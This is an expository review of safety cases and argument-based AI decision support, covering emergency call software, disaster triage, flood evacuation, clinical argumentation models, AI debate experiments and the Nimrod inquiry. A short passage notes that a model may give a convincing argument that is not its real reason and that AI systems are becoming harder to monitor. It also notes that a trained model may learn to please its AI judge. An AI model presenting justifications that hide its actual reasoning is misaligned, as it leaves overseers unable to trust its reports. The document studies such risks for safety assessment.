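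Yet the software was better than the dispatchers at finding arrests. Across all the calls it processed, it detected 85.0% of confirmed arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. Its weakness was false alarms. In 10,000 calls there were about 66 arrests. The software found 56 of them, but it also raised an alert on 2.6% of the other 9,934 calls, which is about 258 false alarms. The share of correct alerts was therefore

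56 ÷ (56 + 258) ≈ 18%.

A dispatcher who ignored an alert would usually have been right. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software also did not explain its predictions. In terms of a decision-level argument, the dispatcher received a claim with no evidence or warrant. An alert such as "Caller said he is gasping: ask if his chest is rising" would take seconds to check, but the trial did not test alerts of this kind.

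If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who else is waiting for an ambulance, so this is partly a question of values.

The trial could have missed a small benefit. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the comparison, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. The software was also not working during a quarter of all calls. A safety case would have to cover what dispatchers do when it stops working, especially if they have come to rely on it.

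### The Welsh safety case

The Welsh Ambulance Service wanted to know whether the same software would be safe in Wales. The Danish results were not enough to establish this, because much of Wales is rural, its English has its own accents and phrases, and some people call in Welsh. Sujan and colleagues note that there may be too few Welsh-language calls about cardiac arrest to train the software well, so the developers would need to argue, with evidence, that it can handle such calls.

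Their study, known as ASSIST, had two parts. One was a set of 15 to 20 interviews with staff such as call handlers, paramedics and managers about the risks they foresaw. The other was a clinical safety case under the NHS standards, which the team planned to build in three steps:

1. Analyse the hazards of using the software in the call centre, and outline an argument that deals with each one.
2. Turn the safety requirements for the call centre into specific requirements for the software and its screen.
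3. Test the software in a simulated call centre, measuring how quickly handlers recognise an arrest and act on it, how heavy their workload feels and what they think of the software.

For example, one hazard might be that a handler waits for an alert while the software fails to process a caller's Welsh. The call centre could require handlers to ask their usual questions whatever the screen shows, and the software to display a warning when it cannot process the caller's language. The team could then time handlers on simulated calls in Welsh.

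The project's published accounts do not show it getting that far. Rees, Holding and Sujan (2023), in *Information governance as a socio-technical process*, report that the team spent most of the two years working out how to share recorded calls legally, with negotiations lasting more than 18 months. A voice can identify a caller even after names are removed. The team thought it neither practical nor right to ask people for consent after such distressing calls. The NHS can presume consent when it uses data for a patient's own care, but testing software for safety did not seem to count as care.

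The University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* reports that the team completed its interviews and the safety requirements for the call centre, and started the safety argument. The Welsh service has not yet deployed the software, according to the university's *More than research*. None of these accounts includes a finished safety case or results from simulated calls.

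The Scottish Ambulance Service tried a safer way to gather local evidence in its *Emergency Call Artificial Intelligence Pilot Trial*. Corti's software processed copies of calls from April to August 2025 while handlers worked as usual, and callers could opt out. This kind of test can show whether the software can interpret Scottish callers' speech without putting them at risk, but not how handlers respond to alerts, which is the stage where the expected benefit disappeared in Copenhagen.

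### Live use ahead of the evidence

Evidence from live operations is scarce for emergency calls in general. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) found 18 studies published since 2021, only two of them randomised trials. One was the Copenhagen trial. The other, by Spangler and colleagues, used AI to help rank less urgent patients when ambulances were short. Staff chose the right priority 68.3% of the time with the AI and 62.5% without it, but Lee, Kim and Chang rated the trial at high risk of bias. Eleven studies developed new models, and none tested its model on independent data from elsewhere.

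There is even less evidence on language models. In the studies that Lee and colleagues found, researchers tried them only on simulated calls or written scenarios. A 2026 review, *Drone-delivered automated external defibrillators in prehospital emergency care*, concludes that current evidence does not establish that language models are effective for live emergency dispatch. Newer models might do very well, but someone needs to test them on real calls.

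Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of American 911 centres are already using, piloting or evaluating AI. This figure includes centres that are only considering it. The people surveyed wanted to start with routine tasks such as transcription and translation.

Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that a 2019 memo had warned of bias related to callers' accents, disabilities and race, and that nobody had addressed this when live use began in 2023. In a safety case, that memo would be a defeater. The department would have had to answer it before switching the system on, or state openly that it accepted the risk. City officials are now considering tracking how long patients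 wait for ambulances, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026).

### Five questions after a disaster

Disaster response usually allows more time than an emergency call, but brings far more information to sort. Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025), in *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, had software answer five questions in a fixed order:

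1. Is this social media post useful for the disaster response?
2. What does it concern, such as injured people, damaged infrastructure or a rescue effort?
3. Does the post show severe damage?
4. Does this satellite image show major damage?
5. Does this drone image show destroyed buildings?

For each question, one AI model gave a confidence score to every possible answer. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, then chose an answer or requested another example. The team ran this program through 1,809 test scenarios and compared it with a simpler one that always chose the answer with the highest confidence score. They also recruited 61 people who had been disaster victims, volunteers or relief workers, and showed them the posts and images but not the confidence scores.

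| Who decided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Trained program | 88% |
| Simpler program | 82% |
| People | 63% |

Dcruz and colleagues also report that the trained program was 60.94% more stable, because the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.15 and the simpler program's was 0.384. These two figures are probably not comparable. If each decision scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, a program that is right 82% of the time has a standard deviation of

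√(0.82 × 0.18) ≈ 0.384,

which matches the simpler program's figure. The same formula gives 0.325 for a program that is right 88% of the time, so the 0.15 seems to come from a different calculation, such as averages over several decisions. Measured the same way, the improvement would be about 15%.

The trained program reportedly earned a perfect score of 5 in 1,736 of the 1,809 scenarios (96%), which is also hard to reconcile with its average score of 1.4.

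The test was also very unlike a real disaster. The software drew each item at random, so a post about one hurricane could lead to a satellite image of another. Only 12 of the 61 people were relief workers or others with an official role, and all of them worked without AI advice. The experiment therefore cannot show whether such advice would help an emergency manager. The model for drone images found only 47% of cases of destroyed buildings, a serious weakness if rescuers rely on it to find survivors.

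The fixed order helps a reviewer somewhat because it leaves a record of each decision, which shows whether a mistake began with the post or the satellite image. But the record is not an argument that anyone can properly challenge. If a manager asks why the program chose "severe damage", the record shows a confidence score, perhaps 0.85, but no reason. To dispute the answer, the manager has to assess the picture from scratch.

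An argument would give the manager something specific to check. For instance, the claim "The north road is passable" could come with a drone image from 14:10 and the assumption that the water has not risen since. A manager who knows it rained at 15:00 could reject the claim without understanding how the AI works. The five-question structure could hold arguments like this, but someone would have to add the evidence, assumptions and exceptions at every step.

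### Arguments hidden in disaster plans

Many disagreements about a disaster begin in plans written years earlier. A plan may promise that residents will share decisions about flood defences, then assign a planning team to "educate" them about decisions the team has already made. The second passage doesn't explicitly contradict the first, but it leaves residents with much less power.

*Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation* (Vasileiou and Derendiaeva, 2026) describes a system for finding such tensions. A language model extracts arguments from a policy document, and fixed rules sort them by whether they stress participation or administration. Other rules then mark which arguments support or undermine each other, and a formula gives each argument a strength. An expert can edit the resulting diagram, and the system then recalculates the strengths.

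The team tested it on 100 extracts from disaster policies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Here 1 would be a perfect score:

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Finding the arguments | 0.91 |
| Finding which arguments are connected | 0.73 |
| Finding the connections and naming the exact type of each | 0.58 |

On the second task, about 30% of the connections the system drew were wrong, and it missed about a quarter of the real ones. A language model working without the rules did much worse. The rules worked best on American documents, which the team had used to develop them.

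Even a perfect score would not show that a plan is safe. The system rates an argument's strength partly by its wording, and rates a firm verb such as "must" higher than a weak one such as "may". A plan that says "Residents must leave by the east bridge" would get the higher rating for "must" even if the bridge floods before they leave. The system also treats every argument in a document as support for the document's stated objective, so it is poorly suited to checking whether the objective itself is wrong.

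It is probably most useful before an event, to help planners notice conflicts over who decides. Vasileiou and Derendiaeva have not yet tested whether it helps planners do this. They warn that an author could reword a plan to score well without changing who holds power, and they want people to stay involved whenever the results are used.

### Before, during and after a flood

Suppose a town uses AI to forecast floods and advise on evacuating a riverside district. Before the flood season, the town can review the system-level case without hurrying. Engineers check the forecasts against past floods. Planners work out the routes, list the hazards and decide what to do if a river gauge fails.

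The town also has to decide how likely a flood must be before people leave, which depends on values. If residents consider being caught in a flood ten times as bad as a needless evacuation, the district should evacuate when the probability *p* satisfies

10*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/11 ≈ 9%.

If they consider it only four times as bad, the limit is 20%. A 15% forecast would then require evacuation under the first limit but not the second, even if everyone trusts it. It is much better to debate the limit well before a flood than during one.

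The residents choose 9%. One evening at six, the AI recommends evacuating by the east bridge. The flood could arrive at midnight and the evacuation takes four hours, so the duty officer has until eight to decide. The argument on her screen reads:

- **Claim:** Evacuate the riverside district now by the east bridge.
- **Evidence:** The forecast gives a 15% chance of flooding by midnight.
- **Warrant:** The town evacuates when the chance is above 9%.
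- **Assumptions:** The river gauge is working, and the east bridge is open.
- **Exception:** If the bridge road is under water, use the north road.

The officer asks a colleague to read the gauge by eye and sends a police car to the bridge, rather than reopening the debate about 9% or trying to assess the forecasting model. Ten minutes later, the police report that the bridge road is under water, so she orders the evacuation by the north road.

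She also has to ask whether tonight's conditions resemble those in which the engineers tested the forecast. If the river is already higher than any level in the records, little evidence supports the 15% figure. The plan needs a rule for this situation that does not depend on the AI, such as evacuating whenever the river passes a certain mark.

Afterwards, investigators need to know what the officer knew at the time. Lee and colleagues recommend that dispatch services record the AI's output, any decision to override it and the final decision. The same records would help here. The absence of a flood does not show that the advice was wrong, because a forecast of 15% implies no flood 85% of the time. Over 40 such forecasts, there should be about six floods. If there were 15 floods, the forecasts would almost certainly be too low. One town might wait decades for that many forecasts, so towns would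 learn faster by pooling their records. The records should include nights when the AI recommended nothing, so that towns can count the floods it missed.

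## Can an AI system set out each recommendation as an argument, and does that help people judge it?

AI systems can now write an argument for each recommendation, but it is less clear whether these arguments help people make better decisions. The main experiments so far concern illegal online content and disputed claims about COVID-19, rather than patient care or flood response.

Developers have tried three main designs. One trains a model to write out the parts of an argument that Toulmin identified. Another has a model list reasons for and against a claim, then combines them with a formula. A third shows the evidence about several options and recommends none of them.

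### Training a model to write the parts

A model can reach a reasonable answer by poor reasoning. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Arguments*, give the example of a patient with a fever and a high white blood cell count. A model suggests a bacterial infection and recommends antibiotics. This looks right, but the model overlooks rising lactate and borderline low blood pressure, two signs of sepsis that call for urgent treatment.

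The team trained small language models to write diagnoses in Toulmin's form. The training has three stages, modelled on a doctor's career:

1. List the facts of the case and the possible diagnoses.
2. Explain how the facts point to the leading diagnosis, and give the medical knowledge behind that explanation.
3. State the final diagnosis, how certain it is and what information is missing.

A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote several versions of each part. An AI judge rated them from 1 to 5, and DeepSeek-R1 merged the best into one argument for the small models to imitate.

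The team then tested the models on 897 published cases. The judge rated the final diagnosis separately from the rest of the argument, and the team converted both ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Diagnosis | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| None, only instructions to argue in this form | 26.3 | 65.5 |
| Correct diagnoses only | 31.7 | 63.7 |
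| Full arguments, all at once | 30.1 | 70.8 |
| Full arguments, in three stages | 32.6 | 72.8 |
| Full arguments, then reinforcement learning | 32.8 | 73.1 |

Compared with training on diagnoses alone, the three stages raised the argument score by nine points and the diagnosis score by less than one. The model learned to argue much better without getting much better at diagnosis, so a reader should not take a well-organised argument as a sign that the diagnosis is right. (The diagnosis score gives partial credit, so 32.6 does not mean that 32.6% of diagnoses were correct. Today's largest models are also far more capable than these small ones.)

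The AI judge that marked the test had also picked the training examples, so the model may have learned to write arguments that this judge scores highly. As a check, three clinicians rated arguments for 50 cases without knowing which model had written them. They gave the three-stage method's arguments 71 and reinforcement learning's 61, although the AI judge had scored the two almost equally. This supports the three-stage training, but also suggests that the AI judge's scores don't reflect some differences that clinicians notice.

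Zhan and colleagues treat Toulmin's rebuttal as a list of rival diagnoses. A safety reviewer would also want exceptions, such as "not if creatinine clearance is below 30". In this design, these exceptions would have to go in the part about certainty.

### Weighing reasons with a formula

An *argumentative language model*, or ArgLLM, writes reasons for and against a claim, and sometimes reasons for and against those reasons. It gives each reason a base score from 0 to 1, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a final strength for the claim. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web version in which users can change a score, add a reason or upload documents, and the program revises its answer.

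DF-QuAD is one widely used formula. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, set it out in two steps. The first step compares the attacks on a claim, with strengths *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, with its supports, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on:

*d* = (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)… − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…

If one side has no arguments, its product is 1. The second step moves the claim's base score *b* up or down:

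- If *d* is positive, strength = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *d*.
- If *d* is negative, strength = *b* + *b* × *d*.

For the earlier patient with atrial fibrillation, the claim "Start dabigatran" has a base score of 0.5. The model generates one support, that the drug lowers his risk of stroke (0.8), and one attack, that it could cause serious bleeding (0.6). Then *d* = 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The program recommends anything that scores at least 0.5, so it recommends the drug.

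A nurse now adds a second attack: the patient has been vomiting for two days, so his kidneys may be failing (0.7). This changes *d* to 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.08. The strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.46, so the program no longer recommends the drug.

If a new blood test showed healthy kidneys, she could add the result as an attack on her own kidney argument. An attack with a strength of 0.9 would cut that argument from 0.7 to 0.07, and the claim would recover to 0.59. This is the same process as defeating a defeater in a safety case. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar use, in which a physician adds a contraindication and the program recalculates its advice.

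Anyone can repeat this arithmetic and see which reason changed the result. But the formula has two weaknesses that matter for safety.

**A repeated objection counts twice.** If the second attack had only reworded the bleeding risk, again at 0.6, the strength would have been 0.48, and the program would have withdrawn the recommendation without any new information.

**The formula has no veto.** Suppose the new test shows a clearance of 28, which rules dabigatran out. If the model scores this attack at 0.95 and two supporting arguments at 0.9 each, the recommendation's strength is 0.52, so the program still recommends the drug. No benefit should outweigh an exception like this one, so a developer should put it in a separate check that blocks the drug whatever the formula's result.

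### Does the weighing improve the answers?

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) compared such methods on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about debates and discussions. For example, the AI had to predict whether a petitioner would win at the US Supreme Court, or which side of a public debate would gain more audience support. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the arguments.

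| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers directly | 74.4% |
| Perplexity Decider, a model that scores preset answers, answers directly | 77.0% |
| ArgLLM with one layer of reasons | 65.7% |
| ArgLLM with two layers | 64.6% |
| Han and colleagues' method with two layers | 78.4% |
| The same method with a base score of 0.5 for the claim | 74.8% |

The ArgLLM did about nine or ten points worse than the model that wrote its arguments. Han and colleagues improved on it by writing reasons from each real speaker's viewpoint and scoring a reason's validity separately from its bearing on the claim. They also used Perplexity Decider's direct answer as the claim's base score. Without that base score, the method was barely better than asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash directly.

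The arguments helped most when Perplexity Decider was unsure. Where it was at least 80% confident, they corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

ArgRAG, a similar approach that applies a formula to documents from a search, did poorly at fact checking. It was less accurate in all six comparisons than a model that just read the documents. But Dejl and colleagues describe ArgLLMs as competitive with other leading methods at checking claims, so the results seem to depend on the task and the set-up. None of these tests measured whether advice was safe, and a persuasive argument may still be wrong.

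### Evidence without a recommendation

Most systems that explain themselves give an answer and then justify it, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". *Evaluative AI* shows several options with the evidence for and against each, and leaves the choice to the person. This is meant to stop people from fixing on a recommendation and accepting or dismissing it without much thought. Engineers who list hazards before they see the AI's list are trying to avoid a similar problem.

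For the patient with atrial fibrillation, the screen might show:

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Start dabigatran now | Lowers the risk of stroke; clearance was 65 on Monday | Vomiting since Tuesday; no kidney test since Monday |
| Repeat the kidney test first | Shows whether the drug is safe today | Delays treatment by a few hours |
| Give no anticoagulant | No added risk of bleeding | The risk of stroke remains |

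This is more useful than "Start dabigatran 150 mg twice a day", but the AI still decides what goes in the table. If it left out the second row or the vomiting, the doctor could make the same mistake as before.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking options with a formula similar to DF-QuAD. In its simplified illustration, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, and diagnoses support or attack treatments. Antivirals and antibiotics each score 0.40, while a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, scores 0.31. Users can challenge any score or add evidence.

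They do not regard the ranking as a final decision, but a doctor in a hurry may treat the top option as a recommendation, which would defeat the purpose. They also say it is unclear whether existing formulas keep the ranking stable when the evidence changes slightly. This is a position paper, so it does not test the idea on users.

### Do people decide better?

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared Evaluative AI with an AI that gave conventional explanations, testing both on people reporting illegal online content under the EU's Digital Services Act. When the AI made no errors, people were right 82.0% of the time with Evaluative AI and 86.7% with conventional explanations. The difference was not statistically significant, but this result does not rule out a real difference. The median decision took 16% longer with Evaluative AI (236 seconds, compared with 204).

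When the AI made errors, accuracy fell less with Evaluative AI. Safety reviewers worry most about this situation, so the extra half-minute may be worth it. But even when people made better decisions, their written justifications were not reliably better.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) set opposing arguments against each other more directly. Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the person could question both. In others, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned side. Each format had 448 sessions.

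| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between two AIs | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single AI adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped people with mainstream views most. They finished with 71% correct after a debate and 56% after hearing a single adviser. Sceptics did about five points better after a debate, but that difference was not statistically significant. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate.

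The comparison is hard on the single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Most tools in real use are right more often than that. Rahman and colleagues' detailed results allow a rough correction. People finished with the right answer in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and in 37% when it was wrong. If an adviser is right with probability *p*, it would therefore match the debate when

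0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*) = 0.70, or *p* ≈ 0.70.

If people responded in the same way, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would give better results on average than the debate. When the adviser was wrong, though, people would still do far worse than with a debate. A hospital might therefore accept ordinary recommendations for routine choices and ask for arguments on both sides where an error could kill a patient.

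*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers richer observations but does not measure performance. Its system turns a set of documents into a diagram of Toulmin's parts of an argument, which a person and a language model can both work on. The model can propose changes, but they take effect only when the person accepts them.

In one of the team's own scenarios, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The program finds 16 items in favour and 4 against. Twelve of the 16 come from studies in mice. In the one clinical trial, tumours shrank in 27.7% of patients given the drug with an existing treatment and in 36.0% of those given the existing treatment alone. The argument for the drug depends on the warrant that what works in these mice will work in people, which does not appear in any of the papers. The diagram lets the researcher object to a specific part of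 the argument.

Vink and colleagues also walked four experts through the program for about an hour each. The experts recognised claims, evidence and counterarguments from their own work, but the diagram could not show how much a piece of evidence should count. A lawyer gave more weight to a Supreme Court ruling than to lower-court rulings, and an immunologist discounted papers that had not been peer reviewed. The sessions did not test whether the program helped any of the four make better decisions.

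### A wrong argument can still persuade

In 140 of the single-adviser sessions, the person began with the right answer and the AI argued for the wrong one. Only 49% still had the right answer at the end. GPT-4o argued mostly from evidence, with very little emotional appeal, so telling staff to watch for emotional language would not have helped much.

People are less likely to abandon a correct answer when they hear both sides in a debate. Among people with mainstream views, this happened in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of sessions with a single adviser. People still finished three in ten debates with the wrong answer.

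A debate can also make a bad option look better than it is. If an AI has to argue for giving dabigatran at a creatinine clearance of 28 mL/min, it will write something plausible. Debate suits choices between two reasonable options, and it should end when a known exception rules one of them out.

Vink and colleagues warn that an explicit argument can still be wrong. It lets a reviewer find the weak point, but only if the reviewer looks for it.

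### The strengths come from the model

In an ArgLLM, people can inspect the formula, but the language model supplies most of the numbers that go into it. If the model wrongly rates kidney failure as unlikely, it will give the nurse's warning a low score, and that error will carry through to the recommendation.

Letting people correct the scores, which is the usual reply, works if they know what the scores should be. Few doctors could say whether "may cause serious bleeding" should score 0.6 or 0.7. With a support of 0.65, raising the attack from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the strength from 0.53 to 0.48, which can change the outcome.

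Editable scores also let people choose the answer they want and then adjust the scores to produce it. Yin, Potyka and colleagues designed a method that adjusts the weights of the links between arguments until a claim reaches a chosen strength. This is useful for tuning film recommendations, one of their examples, but in a hospital the program should record each change and the reason for it. A doctor would often find it simpler to ignore the total score and check whether the patient is still vomiting.

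### Reading takes time

ArgLLM-App allows up to four supports and four attacks for each argument, in two layers. A full argument can therefore contain 73 statements, made up of the claim, 8 reasons for or against it, and 64 reasons for or against those. At ten seconds each, a doctor would need about 12 minutes to read them all, which is roughly the length of a COVID-19 session (about 11 minutes) and far longer than an ambulance dispatcher has.

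Vasileiou and colleagues list as an open question whether inspecting and correcting an AI's argument takes longer than working alone. The answer probably depends on how much of the argument people have to read. Dejl and colleagues stop at two layers to avoid overloading users. The flood officer needed only two assumptions, the gauge and the bridge, because the town had settled the rest before the flood season. A program could show only what might have changed since the last review and keep the full argument for investigators.

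However, one of the experts who saw GroundWork described organising documents by hand as a way of learning to understand them. An AI that does all of this work may save an hour but leave the expert less able to spot a mistake.

### The stated argument may not be the real reason

A language model can write a convincing argument for advice it reached in some other way. Developers often have a second AI read the text in which a model plans its actions, but several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

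How much the model's real reason matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A doctor deciding about one patient needs a good reason to give the drug today. She has one if the evidence is true, the warrant is sound and no exception applies, however the model reached its recommendation. Experienced doctors also sometimes recognise an illness at a glance and work out the justification afterwards.

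Someone writing the system-level case needs to know how the program will behave with the next thousand patients, which depends on its real reasons for recommending a drug. Suppose the program writes that it recommends dabigatran because the patient's clearance is 65, but it actually recommends the drug for almost everyone with atrial fibrillation. The argument would be sound for this patient but would mislead readers about what the program will recommend for others. Testers can check the stated reason by changing the clearance to 25 and running the program again. If it still recommends the drug, the recommendation did not depend on the clearance being 65.

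ArgLLMs partly avoid this problem because the formula produces the final answer from the listed reasons and their scores, but how the model arrived at those scores remains hidden. Han and colleagues' more accurate version leaves more hidden, since it starts from another model's direct answer. If that answer had scored "Start dabigatran" at 0.9, the stroke, bleeding and kidney arguments together would have lowered it only to 0.83. The nurse's warning would no longer have changed the advice, and the diagram would not have shown why the claim started so high.

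### Checking the system's assumptions for one patient

The argument for a single recommendation is a good place to check the assumptions of the system-level case. The hospital or town can go through its safety case, pick out each assumption that could fail in an individual case, and have the software show the relevant facts beside every recommendation:

| The system-level case assumes | The argument on the screen shows | If the assumption fails |
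|---|---|---|
| Glucose readings are less than an hour old | Reading taken at 12:10 by the meter's own clock | The nurse takes a new reading |
| Kidney results reflect the patient's condition today | Clearance 65 on Monday; vomiting since Tuesday | The doctor orders a new test |
| The river is within the range the engineers tested | River at 4.1 metres; highest tested level 3.8 metres | The officer follows the rule that does not depend on the AI |

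The list of assumptions should come from the safety case, and ordinary software should fill in the facts from records and sensors wherever it can. If the AI chose which assumptions to mention, it could leave out the ones it had overlooked in its advice, as it did with the kidney test.

Some assumptions cannot be checked this way. Nobody can tell from one patient whether the hazard log is complete or how often the model makes mistakes, so those questions still belong in the system-level case.

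The individual checks can also show that the system-level case is wrong. Suppose it assumes that 1% of glucose readings are out of date, and nurses on one ward reject 12 of the first 300 as out of date. At 1%, they would expect about 3, and the chance of 12 or more would be less than 1 in 10,000. The excess is a defeater for the safety case, and the hospital has to investigate it even if the nurses caught every bad reading.

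People can also correct the system's arguments. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) presents ArgEval, a system that builds one general argument for each treatment option and then applies it to individual patients. A correction to the general argument applies to every later patient, whereas the program can repeat a mistake that was corrected only in a single recommendation. The team tested ArgEval on treatment for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and found that its guidance agreed with clinical practice.

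A shared correction changes the system's advice for other patients too, and a change that is right for one patient may harm others. If a doctor adds "do not give this drug to anyone who has been vomiting", the program might withhold it from people who have vomited but whose kidneys are fine. The doctor should be able to correct the advice for her own patient at once. The hospital's clinical safety officer can then test the new rule on past cases before it applies to everyone else.

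## Do safety cases make decisions safer?

Nobody seems to have measured whether people make safer decisions with a safety case than without one. The evidence comes mostly from accident inquiries, interviews, and surveys of how many organisations write safety cases. It shows that safety cases can fail badly, but gives little idea of how often they help.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and the automatic fire suppression did not cover. All 14 people on board died. A safety case completed the year before had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

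Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had carried out the first two phases of the safety case and a Ministry of Defence team the third, according to the summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's figures quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

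According to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrod at its base helped to write its safety case, and very few of them knew that it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, when about 40% of the risks still had no proper safeguard, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

The people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record is evidence of safety only if nothing important has changed. But the RAF had modified the aircraft, was flying it harder than before and kept postponing its retirement. The fleet also had a history of fuel leaks, which people had come to treat as normal.

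The inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. This is plausible, because fuel beside a hot pipe is an obvious hazard once somebody looks. But the inquiry made this judgement after the accident, and a crash inquiry can't show how many crashes other safety cases have prevented.

Beyond the Nimrod, Haddon-Cave found that the armed forces routinely paid consultants to write long safety cases for equipment that the consultants might never have seen. Auditors tended to check the process rather than the content. A former railway inspector had already made a similar criticism at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train collision, saying that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

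Even so, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the armed forces keep them. He wanted shorter documents, written in-house with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a British manual on air safety cases, now has a chapter on their pitfalls. Haddon-Cave's advice about staff applies equally to hospitals, where only someone who works on the ward is likely to know that its glucose meters upload readings late.

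### Does arguing for safety create bias?

The best-known objection to safety cases comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not, a tendency psychologists call *confirmation bias*. Hawkins notes that the problems she describes resemble those identified in the Nimrod inquiry.

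An engineer asked to show that a level crossing is safe will collect the signalling test reports. An engineer asked to find out how a train could hit a vehicle there might visit at the end of the school day and see cars queuing across the tracks. The first engineer could make the same visit but has less reason to.

Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

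One proposed remedy is to change the main claim in a safety case. Researchers at York told the Nimrod inquiry that authors should claim "the risks are controlled" rather than "the system is safe", and should identify where more work is needed. Haddon-Cave proposed the name "Risk Case" for a similar reason. This probably helps, but authors can be just as complacent about the new claim. Kelly warns of safety cases in which authors state that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refer the reader to a hazard log, where the actual situation is much messier.

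Another reply is to have someone else attack the argument. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case searched for defeaters, wrote counter-cases and found gaps in it. But Leveson's objection applies to reviewers too. According to one engineer's summary on a mailing list in 2014, she has suggested that a regulator who reads the developer's argument may adopt the developer's way of thinking instead of challenging it. A reviewer who writes a counter-case before reading the developer's argument would be less exposed to this.

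Some engineers doubt that confirmation bias has much to do with safety cases. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post on the same list, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not also suffer badly from it. Another post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports no systematic bias and says that some companies present the same case for the same equipment in both civil aircraft certification and safety case proceedings.

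The posts report the impressions of experienced people, not measurements. If assessors were equally biased in both systems, an observer would see no difference between the systems. So the posts don't show that safety cases are free of bias, but they suggest that abolishing safety cases would not remove it.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare decisions made with and without a safety case. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as weak. All three work on safety cases at the University of York, so they had little reason to be harsh. They also accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk, but reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that engineers only ever write a safety case at the end of a project.

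The main study that Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found was by Rinehart and colleagues, for NASA in 2017. It drew seven claims in favor of assurance cases from published literature and interviews. One is that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone. Another is that they offer a robust way to establish due diligence, which might help a company in court without making anyone safer. There are also reports of large projects that used safety cases successfully, but Habli and colleagues consider these reports little more than detailed anecdotes.

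The formulas for calculating confidence in an argument have the same problem. Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found that the people who propose them usually don't test them by controlled experiment or against past projects, and instead give an example in which the answer looks plausible.

In 2016, Sujan, Habli and colleagues reviewed safety case practice across several industries to ask whether healthcare providers should adopt it. They too pointed out the lack of empirical evaluation.

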